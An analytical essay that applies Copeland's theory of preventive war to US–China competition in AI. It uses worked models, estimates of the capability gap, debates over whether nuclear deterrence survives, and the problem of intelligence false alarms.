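American and Chinese leaders could each conclude that progress in artificial intelligence will soon shift the balance of power against them. The United States leads in AI and might fear that China will catch up. China might fear that the United States will get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Either fear could tempt a government into a preventive attack, but Copeland's conditions apply differently to each.

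Both fears mostly concern systems more capable than those now on sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, and a few experts think it already exists. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. Some writers expect the first state that has it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

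### A leader afraid of losing its lead

According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 the United States had forty notable AI models and China had fifteen. The United States has the strongest armed forces, so it is the dominant state in Copeland's sense. It also shows one of his signs of deep decline, because China has about four times as many people and produces more manufactured goods.

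If China caught up in AI alone, though, that would hardly meet Copeland's condition. It would look more like a power oscillation, because a lead in models depends on chips, money and researchers, and a country that loses it can spend more and win it back.

A leader that loses its lead also ends up equal to its rival, which is a fairly mild decline. In the longest version of the Arden example, with one period now and ten later, a fall in Arden's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.5 is enough to make war the better choice if war destroys a tenth of everything. If war destroys three tenths, Arden's chance would have to fall to about 0.2.

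American leaders may see a rival's ordinary catching up as decline if they expected to lead forever. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier research, and calls that belief hubris.

### A follower afraid of a decisive advantage

Copeland would normally expect China to wait, because its armed forces are weaker than America's and its power has grown for decades. But an American AI breakthrough could quickly reverse that trend. Under his theory, a weaker great power in a bipolar system might attack if its decline is steep, and Segal describes the AI world as bipolar.

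Suppose now that Arden is the follower, and that it will have no chance of winning a war once Belmar has its new AI. There are again eleven periods, each worth 1, and the most Belmar can concede is all of the first. If Arden's nuclear weapons still work after that, a later war would destroy part of what Belmar wants, so Belmar would rather leave Arden an amount equal to that loss than fight. If the new AI makes the weapons useless, Arden can expect to keep nothing after the first period.

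Let p be Arden's chance of winning now and d the share of everything that a war destroys. Attacking is worth 11p(1 − d). Waiting is worth up to 1 + 10d if the weapons will still deter Belmar, and 1 if they won't.

| Share a war destroys | Chance of winning Arden needs, if its weapons will still deter | If they will be useless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 52 percent | 13 percent |
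| 50 percent | No chance is high enough | 18 percent |
| 80 percent | No chance is high enough | 45 percent |

So a country that was behind in AI could rationally start a terrible war it would probably lose, but only if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. That belief would matter much more than which country had the better model.

"Winning" in the table means stopping Belmar for good. An attack that only delayed Belmar would be worth far less, and an attacker may be unable to do more than delay its rival, as Japan was with the United States in 1941.

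### How writers on AI use the idea

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument about the follower's fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is building superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply.

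Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that no government will make a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Debs and Monteiro's model of arming works the same way. In both cases, the threat deters only what the other side can see.

They compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that they never explain precisely how such capabilities would upset the balance of power. Delaney adds that the size of the gap between the two countries' systems matters more than whether either has passed some threshold called superintelligence. He also doubts that Chinese leaders expect to be at America's mercy. If he is right, the follower may lack the fear the whole scheme depends on.

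Americans who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, China and Russia have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike that they hope won't escalate. The United States could race safely only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman find the first two unlikely, and the third requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

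They also say that a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military capability. If the gain were gradual, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see the advantage coming and interfere.

American measures to prevent espionage could make decline look inevitable to China's leaders, even if American officials see those measures as purely defensive. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and has less need to attack. Security good enough to prevent theft would take away this peaceful way to avoid decline.

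Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Copeland for the claim that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war, and ask whether states would do so over AI. They see several reasons to doubt it. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

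However, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The Cuban comparison is weaker than it looks, because the defence secretary told Kennedy that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. The point about science fiction is also getting weaker. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report that the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the American government to hold an exercise on how it would stop China from reaching AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026) reports that the options include strikes on Chinese data centres. The French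 article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* says that Stokes himself calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

CNAS is writing for the leader, while Katzke and Futerman worry mostly about the follower. Officials in each country may therefore be planning to stop a breakthrough by the other, which would resemble the situation of France and Prussia in 1870.

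Estimates of the risk of preventive attack vary widely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the RAND research institute, sets out the variables that would raise or lower it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place RAND's work at the low end and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. According to a summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI may make the pressure to act especially strong, or it may discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they don't know.

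Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the RAND research that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Experts who explain the technology to policymakers may therefore be adding to the danger, he writes. Copeland's theory implies the same, since an accurate briefing could be as destabilizing as a false one.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the follower?

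James Fearon thinks the follower's fear is mostly misplaced, although his work on commitment problems would seem to support it. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that AGI is unlikely to make major cities safe from nuclear attack. A country that can still destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an army with swarms of AI-controlled drones. It can deliver weapons by missile or smuggle them into place beforehand, and if it thinks AI is weakening one method, it can work on another. Fearon concludes that getting to AGI first would not bring the kind of sudden military lead that could justify panic today.

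A simple calculation supports his view. China has around 600 nuclear warheads. Even if an American system had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰).

However, the failures might not be independent. One flaw in a command network could disable hundreds of missiles at once, and superintelligent software might be good at finding such flaws. Lawfare discusses a physical attack described by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which sensors locate every enemy weapon and billions of tiny drones disable them. No one has shown that this could work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about such attacks may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

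In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, even a country far ahead in AI will struggle to impose its will on a nuclear rival, but if it fails, the leader could dominate everyone else. This matches the table above, where the same war goes from never worth starting to worth starting at 18 percent.

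Fearon has the better argument about the next several years, because his opponents' case depends on an attack succeeding almost completely the first time anyone tries it. But a Chinese planner could agree with Fearon and still be nervous. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

### Promising not to use the advantage

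If the follower fears what the leader would do with its strength, the leader could try to reassure it. Patell and Guest work out how the United States might show that it would not "trample" other nations, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

A bare promise is hard to trust for two reasons. First, the gains from breaking it might be enormous, so an aggressive government would promise anything, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. Second, governments change. Chinese leaders might believe the current U.S. president and still not know who will control a superintelligence in ten years, or how having it would change that person. Jagow had the same worry about Russia in July 1914.

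So Patell and Guest look for measures that would deter or prevent trampling. They suggest, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave, and controlling who may use the most dangerous capabilities. They concede that such measures would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample China.

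China is unlikely to be certain of the danger, because it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy China. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 percent chance, conditional on the ones before it, they would put the danger at 12.5 percent. If American policy lowered their estimate of the last to 20 percent, they would put the danger at 5 percent, so reassurance can be useful even if it doesn't produce trust.

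Patell and Guest point out that if China expects to catch up eventually, American restraint has to be believable only until it does.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could go further and agree not to build superintelligence at all. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, a state can expect 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is above about 11 percent.

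That low threshold depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control over its own AI, or the collapse of democracy at home. Someone who thinks those dangers are manageable would give it a higher value.

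They admit that a state may race even if it knows the dangers. In another of their examples, the United States estimates a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government interested only in national survival would then build it. But if it has overestimated the Chinese programme and the true chance is 8 percent, it has accepted a 10 percent risk to avoid an 8 percent one.

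### Estimates of the gap since 2024

Much therefore depends on how far apart the two countries are, and people close to the industry have been publicly estimating the gap for years. Early estimates came from Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, and from Schmidt, a former head of Google, a year before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, gave later ones.

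| Date | Source | How far China was behind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Tsai | Possibly two years |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years |
| December 2024 | Schmidt | It had caught up in the past six months |
| March 2025 | Lee | Three months in some core technologies, ahead in other areas |
| June 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months |

The research group Epoch AI has since measured how long Chinese models took to match the best American ones on a combined index of test scores. The gap averaged about seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four months to fourteen. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports a similar gap for mid-2026. It gives a range of three to six months, which the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model, and puts Epoch's figure closer to seven.

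By that measure, both estimates from spring 2024 were too long by at least ten months. Schmidt then overcorrected. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, so China was close but had not caught up. Schmidt had cut his estimate by two years or more in seven months, while the measured gap can't have shrunk by more than ten months over the whole period.

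This looks like the late and sudden correction that Tessman and colleagues' study suggests in German views of Russia. (Schmidt was speaking in interviews, and a government's secret estimates may be steadier.)

The estimates from 2025 were more accurate. As with the missile gap, though, it helps to know who made them, because most of these people had something at stake. Sacks, for instance, was warning that heavy regulation would lose markets to China.

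### What the gap leaves out

Epoch can test only models that companies release. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. China has unreleased models too, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. If the public gap were seven months, but the best unreleased American models were six months ahead of the American public ones and the best unreleased Chinese models were two months ahead of theirs, the real gap would be eleven months.

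Test scores may also not measure what governments fear. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that definitions based on benchmarks are a poor way to judge strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. They also warned against seeing the competition as a simple, symmetric race.

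A country can also lead in models without leading in military power. The Cipher Brief argues that a gap of a few months matters very little to armies, because they take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Suppose the follower's laboratories are seven months behind the leader's, but its army needs only 24 months to put a new model into service, while the leader's army needs 36. The leader's army would be using AI that its laboratories had 36 months ago, and the follower's army would be using the equivalent of what the leader's laboratories had 31 months ago, so the follower's army would have the better AI.

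In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon, and expected its effect on power to depend on how organizations adopt it. CNAS agrees that AGI would not automatically turn into power. Researchers at OpenAI have noted that long-run economic strength has often mattered more than specific weapons.

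The comparison might no longer hold if AI could also speed up adoption by designing weapons, writing software and training staff. Nobody has good evidence yet on how much time that would save an army.

### Forecasts of progress

People have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, as Defense One noted in November 2026. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on competition mathematics problems a year later. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent. In a 2022 survey of AI experts, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the combined forecast put that even chance at 2047. Rendall and colleagues say many people now expect AGI within a decade.

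An error of this kind changes how large a capability gap a given time lag implies, though it does not show which country will win, since both may be moving faster than expected. If some capability doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind has half the leader's level. If the doubling time is halved, the same lag leaves the follower with a quarter, and if it is halved again, a sixteenth. China could therefore stay seven months behind for years, with every published estimate of that lag correct, and still fall further behind in what its systems can do as progress accelerates.

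### The five judgements compared with 1914

Governments can track AI progress in more detail than the German general staff could track the Russian army. Test results come out within days of a model's release. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains that countries can make informed estimates of each other's total computing power because large computing sites are expensive, use a lot of electricity and rely on a handful of chip suppliers. He adds that nobody can easily check what a rival uses its chips for or how efficient its training methods are. A country may also rent machines abroad.

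The bigger change since 1914 is that forecasts have less room for error. The Russian programme Moltke was judging took several years, so he could be wrong by a year and still have forecast it well. A one-year error about AI would exceed the average gap between the two countries.

The depth of a decline is harder to judge now. A German general knew roughly what forty percent more Russian soldiers could do, even if he exaggerated it, but no planner has seen a superintelligence used in war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a scholar of war, expects AGI to bring some military advantages but is much less sure what they would be. They could be anything from a modest edge to the end of nuclear deterrence, and historical data can't narrow that range much.

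States have more peaceful ways to stop a decline than they had in 1914, and these are better known. A follower can build chip factories, hire researchers, copy published methods, or steal. A leader can restrict exports. Both can negotiate over computing power because its supply is visible, although Brundage warns that past arms control agreements took years to prepare. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection because they think a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. Brundage doubts that outward signs alone would reveal a project's purpose, and he seems more likely to be right, since companies now train their most powerful models in the same kind of buildings they use for everything else.

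The leader's choices can also limit the follower's options. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, observes that whether China races will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it would be to catch up, and that American export controls affect that judgment. Copeland's later work on trade implies that a Chinese government that expected to lose access to chips permanently might react dangerously, as Japan did to losing its oil.

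Chinese leaders don't yet seem to think they have only a year or two to avoid subjugation. In 2026 the American government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but according to The Cipher Brief, Beijing steered them away from the purchases to help its own chipmakers. If Chinese leaders thought they had so little time, they would probably have taken every chip they could get. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

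Intentions are at least as hard to read as they were before the First World War. Jagow had little evidence that Russia meant to attack Germany. Chinese officials have more reason to worry, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He runs a company and does not make American foreign policy, but Chinese officials may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of Go, as a sign of American state power, even though a private firm built it.

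Leaders also understand much better than Moltke did how bad a general war would be, since any president knows what a few nuclear weapons would do. They can be less sure what a limited strike would achieve. Bombs can destroy chips, but thousands of people would still know the methods for training a model, and copies of those methods might survive abroad. If China were seven months behind and a strike set the United States back by twelve, China would lead by five months, but its rival would be enraged and have most of the world's computing power.

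### The argument for taking the fear seriously

A Chinese official could defend the fear with little exaggeration. AI has repeatedly improved faster than experts predicted, and the strongest systems are out of public view. Prominent Americans say they want military dominance. If deterrence failed, the loss might be permanent.

Waiting for proof could also be a mistake. An intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly builds better AI, might take only months, and by the time a rival's new power was obvious, it might be too late to respond. The official could say that Britain and France had years to watch Germany rearm and still reacted late.

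Given what people can know today, this fear is reasonable and in some respects better supported than Germany's was in 1914. An American official could make some of the same arguments about China, though less convincingly, since the United States is ahead. Either government would be foolish to assume in its planning that the other is only pretending to be worried.

### The argument against acting on it

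Even a reasonable fear needs strong evidence to justify an attack, and that evidence may not exist. CNAS warns that governments may be unable to observe the arrival of AGI. Stokes has said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is close to a decisive advantage. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect this 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival was not close. That agency would be very good by the standards of the people who counted Soviet missiles in 1960. Yet its alarms would be right only 32 percent of the time (0.045 out of 0.14), well short of the 75 percent that Arden's chancellor needed. To reach 75 percent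 with the same detection rate, the agency would have to limit false alarms to about 1.6 percent of the years when the rival was not close.

The agency can't learn its false alarm rate from past cases either, because nobody has ever gained a decisive advantage from AI. If its government attacks after a false alarm, the war will destroy the evidence that the alarm was false, and the country's leaders may go on believing that they acted just in time.
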